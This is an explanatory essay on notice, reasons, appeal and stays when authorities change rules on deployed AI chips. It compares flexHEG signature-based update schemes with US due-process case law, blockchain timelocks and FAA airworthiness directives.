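# Notice, appeal and due process when the rules on AI chips change

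## What a rule change on a deployed AI chip is, and what due process asks of it

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The most common kind is the data-centre graphics processor, or GPU. Companies buy accelerators by the thousand, install them in data centres, and use them or rent them out. The United States restricts who may buy the most capable ones, mainly by controlling exports. Some researchers now propose putting rules into the chip itself, so that an outside authority could change what a deployed accelerator (one already sold and installed) will compute. The authority would make the change through a policy update, which is a piece of signed software. This proposal raises the large question of whether anybody should hold that power, and the narrower procedural question of who may propose a change, who must agree to it, and what the people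 affected can do about it. Lawyers have worked on the procedural question in other settings for more than a century.

### Signed firmware and who controls it

Every modern accelerator runs firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its clock speeds, memory and links to other chips. The manufacturer digitally signs this firmware with a private key that it keeps secret, and permanently stores the matching public key, or a fingerprint of it, in the chip at the factory. When the chip starts, a small program that cannot be altered uses the public key to check the signature, and loads the firmware only if it was signed with the private key.

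Control of the chips is therefore split between their owner and whoever holds the private key. The owner can unplug, resell or destroy the chips, but only the key holder can write new firmware for them. The cryptography does not prevent the key holder from signing firmware that slows or blocks some kinds of computation.

The key holder still needs somebody to install the update, and the owner controls the building and the network. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose accelerators that could enforce rules set from outside, but they concede that an owner could block any remote "stop" signal. They therefore suggest making installed rules expire after a fixed period, such as three months. The chip would then stop, or run only a limited set of permitted computations, until it received a new update, which might need the signatures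 of several states. The owner could then no longer refuse a change by doing nothing.

Vendors sign the updates for accelerators in data centres today, and owners normally choose whether and when to install them. Nvidia, the largest maker of accelerators, has just narrowed that choice for some customers, but only for its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence. In December 2025 Nvidia presented this software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". It places a small program on the owner's servers that sends data on power, faults and configuration to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia describes the program as read-only and publishes its source code. On newer chips, the program also collects signed measurements of the firmware, which Nvidia compares with its reference values to return a pass or fail.

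In a press release of 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neocloud" providers (firms whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, would let them verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that NVIDIA gave no start date and cites an estimate that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best.

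None of this changes what a chip will compute. When the software first appeared, Nvidia told CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star reposted, that neither the company nor outsiders could use it to disable chips: "There is no kill switch." But for one class of customers, the decision to install the software has passed from owner to vendor within a year, by announcement. The integrity check covers whether firmware is up to date, so it would presumably reveal an owner who keeps an old version.

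Congress may add a legal duty to put a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), would make the Commerce Department require one within a year of enactment. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic on-site audits. In November 2026 negotiators were still considering the bill for the annual defence act. The duty would apply when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so an accelerator that stays with its first owner appears to fall outside it. Vendors could probably comply. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia representatives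 telling him so, although a trade association that includes Nvidia had called the mandates "potentially infeasible".

### One update and the people it reaches

Suppose a company owns 10,000 AI chips and rents 2,000 of them to a cloud customer. A policy update will cap any linked job at 1,000 chips when the current firmware expires in 90 days. A linked job is a single computation spread over chips that exchange data as they work.

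The chip owner keeps all 10,000 chips running, but the largest job it can sell falls from 10,000 chips to 1,000. Customers who need more will look for a provider whose chips have not received the update, if one exists. The manufacturer has to sign and distribute the update, then answer to buyers whose chips now do less than what they paid for.

The cloud customer may be worse off than either. Suppose it has planned a training run that needs 2,000 chips for 60 days and starts on day 60. By day 90 the run is half done. The other half would have taken 30 days on 2,000 chips but takes 60 on 1,000, so the run finishes on day 150 instead of day 120, or later if restarting it at half size makes it less efficient. Meanwhile the customer keeps paying for the other 1,000 chips unless its contract provides otherwise. The customer may also be the last to learn of the update, which goes to the owner and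 reaches the customer only if the owner passes the news on.

The cloud customer has its own users, perhaps a hospital or a software firm waiting for the finished model. They have no contract with the chip owner and may not know its name. States also have a stake, since they may write the rules, own accelerators, or depend on chips whose rules a foreign government can influence. The Decoder reports that China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors that would give the United States access. Nvidia denies that they do.

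### What due process consists of

Due process is the principle that a government may not take away a person's liberty or property without a fair procedure. In the United States it rests on the Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the Constitution. Lawyers divide it into several protections, each with a clear meaning for the cloud customer whose run is half finished.

Notice means telling people what the authority intends, early enough for them to act. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025), a talk on rule-enforcing chips, makes a version of this a design requirement: the owner should be able to trust that the hardware will restrict computation only under openly disclosed policies. Reasons are the authority's grounds, given in enough detail for somebody to answer them. A hearing is the chance to give that answer, and can range from an exchange of letters to something close to a trial. The decision-maker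 should be impartial, with no stake in the result. An appeal takes the decision to somebody else who has the power to change it, and a stay suspends the decision in the meantime. The stay is easy to overlook but often matters most. Without one, winning an appeal on day 200 doesn't help the customer with a run that already finished late, on day 150.

These constitutional protections bind governments. If Nvidia changed its firmware for its own commercial reasons, the owner would have to rely on its contract and on consumer or competition law. If a government ordered Nvidia to sign the change, the order would be open to a constitutional challenge.

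### Rules and individual decisions

How much notice and appeal anyone can demand depends first on whether the update is a rule or an individual decision. A rule binds a whole class for the future, while an individual decision concerns a named party on its own facts. American courts treat the two very differently, a distinction that goes back to two tax disputes in Denver.

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the first case in Open Casebook's *The Structure of Administrative Law*, the city charged the owners of lots along a street for paving it. The owners could file written objections, but the city decided what each lot owed without giving them a hearing. The Supreme Court held that written objections were not enough and that the owners should have had a chance to argue their case and, if need be, offer proof.

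The Court decided the second dispute, *Bi-Metallic Co. v. Colorado* (Holmes, 1915), seven years later. The state had ordered a forty per cent increase in the valuation of every taxable property in Denver. A property company complained that it had not been given a hearing, but the Court held that it had no right to one. The Court reasoned that the increase applied to everyone alike, whereas the paving charge had fallen on a small number of people, each on individual grounds. Government could not function if everyone affected by a general measure had a right to speak before its adoption, and citizens who disliked the measure had direct or remote influence over the officials who made it. Instead of a hearing, US statutes now usually require notice and comment for rules, in which an agency publishes a proposal and considers the public's written responses.

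The cap in the example is a rule as it stands. It covers every accelerator of its type, it looks to the future, and nothing in it depends on who the owner is or what the owner has done. The expiry date is part of the rule as well, even though an owner who last updated yesterday gets more time than one whose firmware is about to lapse. A few small changes would turn it into an individual decision:

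- The update lists the serial numbers of this owner's 10,000 chips.
- The authority grants exemptions from the cap and refuses one to this cloud customer.
- After an audit, the authority withholds the next firmware from this owner while renewing everybody else's.

Petrie and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in technical terms. They expect a ruleset to be generally the same for everyone, which makes it hard to use against a particular actor. They class operating licences and location checks separately as "discretionary enforcement", aimed at a specific device or actor. A cap written in general terms would be harder to classify if only one company linked more than 1,000 chips of the model it covers. The cap is a rule on its face, but the company could fairly say that it resembles a paving charge on a single lot.

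Another difficulty in applying the Denver cases to chips is that the Court could deny a hearing partly because Denver's taxpayers had some political power over the people who taxed them. A chip owner in Malaysia has no such power over BIS, and a cloud customer anywhere has little over a committee of several states. The usual reason for giving less procedure when the measure is a rule is therefore much weaker for them.

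### When the hearing may come after the loss

For individual decisions, the next question is how much procedure is due and when. The leading authority is Justice Powell's opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote to him that it had tentatively found that his disability had ended. The agency gave its reasons and offered him time to submit more evidence. He disputed the finding in writing, but his benefits still stopped. He could have asked for reconsideration and later for a full hearing. Instead he sued, arguing that he was owed the hearing before his benefits stopped.

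The Court ruled against him by six votes to two, as FindLaw records. Due process requires an opportunity to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner", and what that means in a given case depends on three factors:

1. The private interest that the official action affects.
2. The risk that the existing procedure will produce a wrongful loss, and how much extra or different safeguards would probably reduce it.
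3. The government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of the added procedure.

On the first factor, Powell noted that a claimant who eventually won would receive full back payment, so the harm came from the wait. He admitted that the wait exceeded a year and that the hardship might be significant. But disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. The Court had required a full evidentiary hearing before a temporary loss only for welfare, because a recipient who was wrongly refused it might have nothing to live on. On the second factor, the decision usually depended on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing, and much less on whether a witness was believable. The third factor, the government's interest in avoiding the expense and delay of a hearing in every case, also weighed against requiring one before benefits stopped.

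So a full hearing can come after the loss if there is some reliable check beforehand, if winning later can undo most of the damage, and if the person can cope in the meantime. Eldridge had notice, reasons and a chance to reply in writing before his payments ended. American courts also let officials act before a hearing in real emergencies, such as when they need to destroy spoiled food.

Now suppose the authority refuses the cloud customer an exemption from the 1,000-chip cap. The first factor favours the customer more than it favoured Eldridge in one respect, because he could receive back payments if he won, while the customer would get no compensation for a late training run. But a company can usually survive the delay, and a court might question whether the customer had any property right to the exemption at all. The risk of error depends on the ground for refusal. If the only issue is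 how many chips the job links, the chips can count them and a hearing would add little. Testimony and questioning help most in disputes over intent, such as when the authority suspects that the customer means to misuse the result. In an example from Petrie and colleagues, hardware cannot detect whether a user searching for software vulnerabilities intends to repair them or exploit them.

The government's interest is strongest in an emergency, which is why Dalrymple wants chip policies that could change as often as every ten minutes. An authority that has set a date 90 days away cannot easily claim the same urgency. It has time to send reasons and read a reply before the cap applies, and it would have trouble explaining under the *Mathews* factors why it did neither.

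### Five questions for any rule-changing power

The constitutional test applies only to governments, and American courts apply it after the fact. Five more practical questions apply to any regulator, company or group of states that can change what people may do with equipment or services they already depend on.

1. Who proposes the change?
2. Who approves it, and could they refuse?
3. What notice and reasons do the owner and the cloud customer receive, and how long before the change takes effect?
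4. Who can appeal, and to whom? A right that belongs only to the chip owner leaves the customer relying on the owner to use it.
5. Does the change wait for the appeal? In the example, that is the difference between a run that ends on day 120 and one that ends on day 150.

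## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees: approval by signature

Petrie and colleagues call their rule-enforcing accelerators flexHEGs, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Each would hold an AI chip, its memory and a smaller chip called the guarantee processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Everything going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could block a computation that breaks the installed rules. If someone tried to cut the enclosure open, sensors would trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys inside and, in some versions, permanently disables the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

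An owner who thought a rule unfair could not remove it and would have to persuade the parties who sign the rules to change it. Most of the owner's protection would therefore have to come from the signing procedure. Researchers have worked out that procedure in some detail, but *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), citing recent surveys, describes on-chip enforcement as still largely confined to policy proposals.

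### How a chip accepts new rules

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a basic version of the procedure in an appendix:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer writes the public keys of the approvers into the guarantee processor. The approvers would probably be major states or groups of states.
2. Every approver signs the new firmware, which contains the rules. If one signature is missing, the guarantee processor rejects the update.
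3. The update states its own lifetime, and a clock inside the device counts it down. Three months is the usual example, but the first versions might last only one month so that the approvers could fix bugs quickly.
4. The owner installs the next update before the lifetime runs out. Otherwise the device locks down or, in some versions, falls back to a baseline ruleset that allows only limited computation.
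5. If the approvers cannot agree on a new update, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the current one.

The owner can deliver the update to the chips by any means, so the procedure also works in a data centre with no internet connection.

The extension in step 5 opens a loophole. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter ruleset after new evidence of danger, and one of them also secretly signs an extension of the old ruleset for its own data centres. Those chips cannot detect that a newer update exists, so the approver has in effect granted an exemption that nobody else can see or contest. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring more signatures for an extension, having chips report which firmware they run, or keeping each approver's private key in a device that numbers everything it signs. They admit that the numbering scheme needs more research, and that an owner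 could evade the reporting by claiming that some chips were lost in transit.

### Unanimity or a count of votes

Under the basic procedure, any approver can veto a change. Aarne and Petrie regard this as the main protection against abuse, because it prevents any group of states from imposing a rule for its own political ends. But it also lets the approver least worried about a risk decide how much risk everyone accepts, and adding approvers slows agreement. A state that has secretly broken the controls on its own chips could also refuse to sign any change, leaving its rivals bound by rules it no longer follows.

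The alternative is to require *k* votes out of *n* to approve an update. States could hold different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think that some large multinational companies might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote.

If an update needs *k* of *n* votes to pass, its opponents need at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes to block it, which leaves fewer than *k* for its supporters. When seven of ten votes are needed, blocking takes four, because if only three are opposed, the other seven can still pass the update. Aarne and Petrie put the number needed to block at *n* − *k*, which is one too few. A state that relied on their formula and bargained for three of the ten votes would not have a veto.

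Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise combine against them. The majority might approve a rule that slows down one type of chip that a single state mainly uses. The rule would be general in form, and a guarantee processor that only counts signatures would accept it. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some states may want a supermajority to be able to restrain one powerful member, particularly if they are unsure who that member will be.

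In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also allow an update to change who may approve later updates and how many votes those updates need. They suggest requiring fewer votes to adjust a number within an agreed range than to rewrite the whole ruleset. If the ruleset allowed a cap anywhere between 500 and 5,000 linked chips, a small majority could halve the 1,000-chip cap in the running example without a vote on the rest of the ruleset.

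Dalrymple wants "a quorum to change the quorum", so that one government or a few could start the system and admit others later without making new chips. But if seven of ten approvers could authorize an update, they could also lower the threshold to six or delete the keys of the three who voted against them, unless changes to the voting rules needed more signatures than other updates. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), which describes the first version of the design, lists the effects of changing the voters as an open question, along with faulty updates and stolen or deleted keys.

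### Day 90 without an agreement

In the earlier example, the owner has 10,000 chips and the cloud customer's 2,000-chip training run is half finished on day 90. Suppose ten approvers have one vote each, and six have signed the 1,000-chip cap while four refuse. The cap fails whether approval requires unanimity or seven votes, but the current firmware still expires. What happens next depends on how the designers configured the chips.

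| Setting | Chip owner on day 90 | Cloud customer |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown, with no extension | All 10,000 chips stop | The run stops. If the approvers settle after 30 days, it ends on day 150 without the cap or day 180 with it |
| Any one approver can extend | All chips keep working under the old rules | The run ends on day 120, as planned |
| Six of the ten must sign an extension | All chips keep working only if at least two supporters of the cap sign | The run ends on day 120 if they sign, and stops if they don't |
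| Baseline ruleset, here allowing clusters of up to 100 chips | The owner can rent out small clusters only | The run stops. On 100 chips, the remaining half would take 600 days |

These dates assume that the customer has saved its progress and loses nothing in restarting, and that any extension lasts at least 30 days.

The majority setting favours the cap's supporters, though it looks like a sensible compromise. The four opponents cannot extend the old rules alone, but the six supporters can withhold their signatures and let 10,000 chips stop working until the opponents accept the cap. This pressure would harm the owner and the customer, who have no part in the negotiation. If one signature is enough, any of the four can keep the old rules in force indefinitely, and expiry no longer gives anybody a reason to agree.

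Aarne and Petrie recognize both problems. With three approvers, a majority requirement lets two of them coerce the third. They also consider the argument for openly accepting such vetoes, which is that AI development may affect all of humanity, so perhaps it should proceed only while every major party consents. They find this most workable if the veto covers only chips used for research and development, and chips that serve existing models can fall back to a baseline.

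If a seventh approver signs, the cap takes effect under the seven-vote threshold and the run ends on day 150. Under unanimity there is still no cap, but the customer's chips may stop working if nobody can keep the old rules in force.

### Limits on what the approvers can do

Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline ruleset to a "bill of rights", because it would guarantee some computation whatever the approvers decided. It could allow any work on a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside, as well as particular jobs that authorities had irrevocably approved, such as running a model they had found safe. With a generous baseline, expiry would do less damage, and a state might accept majority voting because it could fall back on the baseline if it were outvoted.

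Because the baseline must survive anything the approvers do, they cannot force owners to install a corrected version, so a security hole in it could last as long as the chips. Petrie and Aarne add that a high baseline would leave little for the rules to govern, while a low one would be almost the same as having none. According to both studies, early flexHEGs probably could not include a baseline, and a major state is unlikely to tolerate being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. Irrevocable approvals are also risky, because people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. In any case, a baseline of this kind would be of little help to the customer with a 2,000-chip run.

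Another protection is a limit on future rules. Dalrymple wants updates that can irreversibly rule out certain later policies, so that governments can make credible promises about what they will never restrict. Aarne and Petrie like the idea but doubt that anybody could write such limits precisely enough. A chip can check that a new cap is not below 500 linked chips, but it cannot readily check that a ruleset avoids favouring one state over another. Approvers who could not lower the cap might also get the same result by limiting memory or bandwidth.

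The simplest protection is to leave out forced updates. Owners would then install only updates that gave them more options, so the rules could loosen but never tighten. In the running example, the owner would decline the cap and the customer would finish on day 120. This gives the owner a veto, but the approvers could not tighten the rules when they learned of a new danger, or make owners repair a security flaw. Aarne and Petrie can imagine using this design after a serious AI incident. States might first ban all large workloads on new chips and then permit them type by type. Even then, better algorithms could eventually make computations below the original limit dangerous.

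### Operating licences for particular devices

The rules discussed so far apply to everybody, whereas an operating licence is a signed permission for a particular device, usually with an expiry date. An authority might require one only for very large training runs, or for any use. If a chip needs a licence to do anything, the authority can switch it off by declining to renew the licence. Aarne and Petrie warn that such licences would give a government substantially more power over individual users. They also suggest that when a state claims to have lost chips it may have hidden, refusing to license those chips would reassure other states.

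Requiring more signatures to update a ruleset protects people who rely on the current rules, because it makes change harder. But a user needs a licence to keep working, so requiring more signatures on it makes the work easier to stop. If a licence from any one of ten governments is enough, the chip stops only if all ten refuse. If seven must sign, any four can stop it, and if all ten must sign, any one can. Petrie and colleagues mention requiring signatures from all or most governments as a way to ensure international accountability, but this would be more dangerous for the chip's owner than requiring only one.

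Refusing a licence is an individual decision, the kind for which American courts are most likely to require a hearing. But a refusal could leave very little for anyone to challenge, because people can read a new ruleset, while the only sign of a refusal may be that no licence file arrives. Petrie and colleagues point out that a licence proves it was issued, but that it is technically harder to prove that an authority has not issued one. An owner whose chips stop might be unable to tell whether the authority had refused the renewal or mislaid the request. Only a law or a treaty could oblige the authority to explain itself in writing.

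Licensing has attracted more interest than the procedure around it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks through an accelerator so that it stops working unless it has been recently authorised. The paper leaves approval by several independent bodies to future work. Representative Foster, in the talk *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, described a US bill that would order a study of time-limited licences but not require them. He wants a chip to stop working once somebody has determined that it was smuggled. A company that bought the chip in good faith would want to dispute that finding before the chip stopped.

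*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes one draft US bill as prohibiting features that could "disable functionality without due process". An owner could base a challenge on that wording, but the phrase alone doesn't specify who would hear the challenge or whether the chip would keep running in the meantime.

### Notice, reasons and appeal in the flexHEG design

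The flexHEG procedure specifies with unusual precision who approves a change, but it provides much less for an owner or customer who objects to one.

Owners could at least read the rules. Petrie and colleagues planned in 2024 for open-source firmware that owners could compile themselves. But Aarne and Petrie's procedure sets no minimum time between publishing a rule and its taking effect, so the owner gets whatever remains of the current lifetime as notice. If approvers sign the cap on day 89, the owner in the example gets one day's notice, while a competitor who renewed on day 88 gets almost three months. Petrie and Aarne treat this delay as a drawback, because owners can use it to ignore a new rule, and as a reason to shorten the lifetimes.

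The procedure does not require the approvers to give reasons and provides no appeal. To reverse an update, an owner would need the same approvers to sign another one. Owners have no vote unless they are among the few companies powerful enough to bargain for one, and cloud customers have no role.

Two milder versions of the technology are fairer to owners. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner voluntarily places its chips under a rule for a fixed period and cannot withdraw early. The owner has consented to the rule, though its customers may not have. The second version verifies how people use chips but doesn't block any use. An owner who thinks a demand for verification is illegal can refuse it and argue afterwards, so the dispute comes before any loss of computing power. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification would probably also be more stable,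 because a state that caught another cheating could respond at once.

Later proposals have filled only part of the gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into its rules, an institution that enforces them and resolves disputes, and the technical mechanisms. It analyses only the mechanisms and sets aside legal and commercial frictions. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a model for governing AI agents already in use, covers more of the gap. It separates a slow process, in which people decide whether to issue or renew a signed licence, from a fast one, in which the chip enforces the licence's computing budget offline. A group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow holder would keep the signing key. The paper keeps decisions about whether an agent has caused harm off the chip, on the ground that they cannot be made in hardware. Notice and a hearing would fit naturally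 between renewals.

### Timelocks

Software can enforce a notice period fairly easily. Some blockchain networks already do this with a timelock, a program that holds an approved change for a set time before it takes effect. A governance proposal on Tally, a website for voting on such proposals, separately defines the "exit window" as the time users actually have to leave before an unwanted upgrade.

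Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of the Ethereum blockchain, has a fairly long process for changing its software. Holders of its token vote on changes for at least 14 days. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* then requires an approved change to wait eight days on Arbitrum. Next, a message to Ethereum must pass through a challenge period, followed by another three-day wait. The delays give users who object time to withdraw their money. With the recommended preliminary poll, the whole process takes at least 42 days.

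Nine of the twelve members of an elected Security Council can change the software without delay, but only in "a true security emergency", and they must afterwards publish a report explaining what they did and why. For routine changes, nine signatures let the council skip the vote but not the waiting periods. The constitution recommends that no organisation have more than three of the twelve seats, so that none can veto a decision, which by the formula above takes four members (12 − 9 + 1).

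A guarantee processor could apply the same kind of delay. It already needs a reliable clock, and it would also need proof of when the approvers published the update. For a different purpose, Petrie and Aarne suggest checking that a file's digital fingerprint appeared on a public blockchain some time earlier. That method should work here too.

Suppose the approvers publish the cap on day 90 and the chips hold it for eleven days. On day 101, the customer's run would have 19 days of full-speed work left. That work would take 38 days on half the chips, so the run would end on day 139 instead of day 150. A 30-day delay would let it finish on day 120. In both cases, the chips would lock down on day 90 unless the old rules remained valid during the wait, so a timelock for chips has to automatically extend the old rules.

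A fixed delay does little for people who need longer than that to leave. Lido, a service that pools users' money to earn rewards on Ethereum, faced this problem because its withdrawal times vary. *LIP-28 Dual Governance*, the proposal for its current system, rejects ordinary timelocks for that reason. As Lido's *Dual Governance 101* explains, an approved change waits four days, and objecting users can lengthen the wait by locking up their tokens. The extra delay starts at five days when they lock 1 per cent of all the tokens, and rises to 45 days at 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, all changes also stop until the objectors have withdrawn their money, which Lido's *Participating in Dual Governance* calls a "rage quit".

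Lido's system gives a formal role to people who hold no vote on the change. Chip owners could have a similar role, since each accelerator can sign a message and the approvers' system could count objections by chip. But the companies with the most chips would then have the most power to delay a limit on large training runs, and they are its most likely targets. Cloud customers would still depend on the owner to object for them. An owner also can't leave as easily as a Lido user can, because it would have to sell chips that the new rule had just made less valuable.

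Any delay conflicts with Dalrymple's wish for updates every ten minutes in an emergency, when even a day's notice might be far too long. Arbitrum has a slow route for ordinary changes and a fast one for emergencies. This would suit chips too, but the fast route can do much more than change general rules. In April 2026 Arbitrum's Security Council used its emergency power against a single account, freezing 30,766 units of Ethereum's currency linked to a $292 million theft, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council installed software that could impersonate the account holder, moved the money to a frozen address and restored the original software, all in one step.

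Advance notice would have let the thief move the money. Most of the people who replied to the council's post approved of the action, but several asked the council to publish criteria for using the power again, including who may request such an action and what safeguards would prevent abuse. The software had checked only that nine members signed, so the members had to judge whether there was a true emergency.

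The dispute soon moved to an ordinary court. While Arbitrum's token holders were considering whether to release the money to a fund for the theft's victims, a lawyer named Gerstein served a restraining notice on behalf of people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea. With permission from a federal court in New York, he served it by posting it on the network's discussion forum, in *Approve Release of Frozen ETH*. His side argued that North Korean hackers had carried out the theft, so the money was North Korean property that the creditors could claim. The Defiant reports that the court later let the vote go ahead but left open whether the creditors could collect the money.

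Chips could not judge an appeal, just as Arbitrum's software could not settle who owned the stolen money. A guarantee processor could reject an update that came without a statement of reasons, but it could not tell whether the reasons made sense. It could, however, enforce a stay. The manufacturer could install the public key of an independent tribunal alongside those of the approvers, and the tribunal could sign an order suspending the cap for 60 days. An owner has an incentive to block an order to stop computing, but would want to deliver this one. The order would also have to extend the old rules for the same 60 days, because otherwise the owner could win the stay and still have 10,000 chips lock down on day 90.

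## Airworthiness directives: changing machines already in service

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regularly changes the rules for machines that other people own and are already using. When it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, an engine or a part, and expects it in others of the same design, it issues an airworthiness directive. The directive can require an inspection, a new part or new software, or ground a whole fleet. Under the governing regulation, eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), an operator who has not complied breaks the law again on every flight.

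One FAA official signs each directive. The flexHEG design protects chip owners mainly by requiring several signatures, whereas aircraft owners rely on the steps the FAA must take before that official signs and on court review afterwards. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires most of those steps. It governs how US agencies make most rules, but not export control rules.

### The standard path

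Under the Act, a rule normally goes through these steps:

1. The agency publishes the proposed rule, or a description of the subjects and issues, in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette.
2. Anyone may send written comments, including people and companies abroad. The Act sets no minimum period.
3. The agency considers the comments and publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose. Courts expect it to answer every significant comment, meaning one that would be a reason to change the rule if it were correct.
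4. The rule takes effect no sooner than 30 days after publication.
5. People whom the rule harms may ask a court to review it.

Any interested person may also petition the agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule. The agency can refuse if it gives brief reasons, and judges seldom overturn a refusal. A chip owner with this right could ask the authority to lift the 1,000-chip cap if new evidence showed that larger jobs were safe.

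An airworthiness directive can take years to complete. In August 2013 the FAA proposed one on replacement cylinders made by Airmotive Engineering for the piston engines of small aircraft, after some cylinder heads had cracked or come off. As the FAA explained in its final rule of August 2016, it received more than 500 comments, most of them hostile. It extended the comment period, put failure reports and risk analyses in the public file, and asked a team of its experts from several offices to reconsider. The team still recommended removing the cylinders, but gradually and without repeated inspections, which did not reliably detect cracks.

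The FAA then published two revised proposals and took comments on both. It also met the National Transportation Safety Board, the independent accident investigator, which had disagreed with the FAA's approach but accepted it after seeing the data. The FAA largely agreed with commenters who said it had underestimated the cost, and raised its estimate from $5,732 to $14,240 per engine. The final directive covered about 6,200 engines at a total cost of about $88.6 million, and took effect 35 days after publication. By then three years had passed, a long time to leave in service a part that the regulator considers dangerous.

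Even a fast version of this path would help the cloud customer in the running example, who might first hear of the cap on day 89 under the basic flexHEG procedure. For the cap to take effect on day 90, the authority has to publish the final rule by day 60. With 45 days for comments, it has to publish the proposal by day 15. If the customer could then get the chips a month earlier than planned, its run would finish on day 90, just as the cap took effect.

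### Good cause and the three routes

An agency may skip the comment period for "good cause", when prior notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". Good cause also allows it to shorten the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, but it must justify this separately. It must publish its reasons in both cases, and a court can reject them. Courts read the exception narrowly, and an agency whose own delay created the urgency may be unable to rely on it.

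The FAA therefore has three routes to a directive, and it has used all of them for the Boeing 737 MAX. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The FAA grounded the fleet by emergency order on 13 March 2019.

For the permanent repair, the FAA published a proposal on 6 August 2020 and took comments until 21 September. It published the final rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), on 20 November. (Directives on Boeing aircraft share this title, so the year distinguishes them.) Before the aircraft could fly again, owners had to install new software that compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time they detect a high angle. This software requirement is probably the closest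 thing in aviation to a policy update. The FAA waived the 30-day wait because the directive let owners end a grounding that had lasted more than 20 months.

On the second route, the FAA adopts the directive immediately and takes comments afterwards, as in an interim final rule. It did this when it required owners to modify flight-deck panels that a manufacturing change had left with poor electrical grounding (FAA 2021), and in a July 2020 directive on a biocide in 737 MAX fuel tanks.

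In an emergency, the FAA sends the directive straight to the owners it knows of, and the directive binds them on receipt. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of a 737-9 in flight. The next day the FAA prohibited flights of similar aircraft until owners had inspected them using a method approved by an FAA manager. The FAA published the directive on 18 January, which made it binding on everyone else (FAA 2024).

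The first directive on the 737 MAX combined the emergency route with immediate adoption. The FAA sent it to known owners on 7 November 2018, nine days after the first crash, then published it on 6 December for anyone the agency had not reached (FAA, 2018).

| | 737 MAX software, 2020 | 737 MAX flight manuals, 2018 | 737-9 door plugs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Proposal first | Emergency, then immediate adoption for other owners | Emergency |
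| Notice before it bound owners | 106 days from the proposal | None for known owners, 15 days for others | None |
| Comments | For 46 days before adoption | For 47 days after publication | For 46 days after publication |
| US aircraft | 72 | 45 | 144 |

The 2018 directive gave owners three days to add instructions to the flight manual on what pilots should do if the nose kept dropping. The FAA called it interim action and said it might amend the rule in response to comments. The comment period closed on 22 January 2019, and the second aircraft crashed on 10 March. It's hard to say whether an earlier exchange with pilots would have produced a better rule, but acting quickly was not enough to prevent the second crash. An authority that changes AI chips in an emergency could make the same mistake, so it would need a fixed date to review its decision.

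### What commenters can change

The FAA received about 230 submissions on the 2020 proposal, including from pilots' unions, foreign regulators, Air China and the families of people who died on the Ethiopian Airlines flight. The submissions changed the proposal fairly little. The draft had required a test flight "before further flight", which airlines could not have obeyed literally because a test flight is itself a flight. After the trade group Airlines for America asked about it, the FAA changed the wording to "before any other flight". In response to Ethiopian Airlines, the FAA accepted a new Boeing bulletin as a way of installing the software. Boeing corrected the time for a sensor test from 40 hours to 10. The FAA also adjusted two cockpit checklists after reading comments and testing the procedures with airline pilots from several countries.

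The FAA refused the larger requests. About thirty comments concerned whether two sensors were enough, and many of them asked for a third. Other commenters wanted the aircraft grounded permanently. The FAA kept two sensors and lifted the grounding, but it published its answers to both objections, so a court could later check its reasoning.

Comments also catch errors. In its 2024 directive, the FAA estimated up to eight hours of work per aircraft at $85 an hour, or $680. The total for 144 aircraft would be $97,920, but the FAA put it at $12,240, which covers only one hour per aircraft. The mistake hardly mattered because passengers were at risk, but a similar one in a chip rule could make a restriction seem much less expensive than it is.

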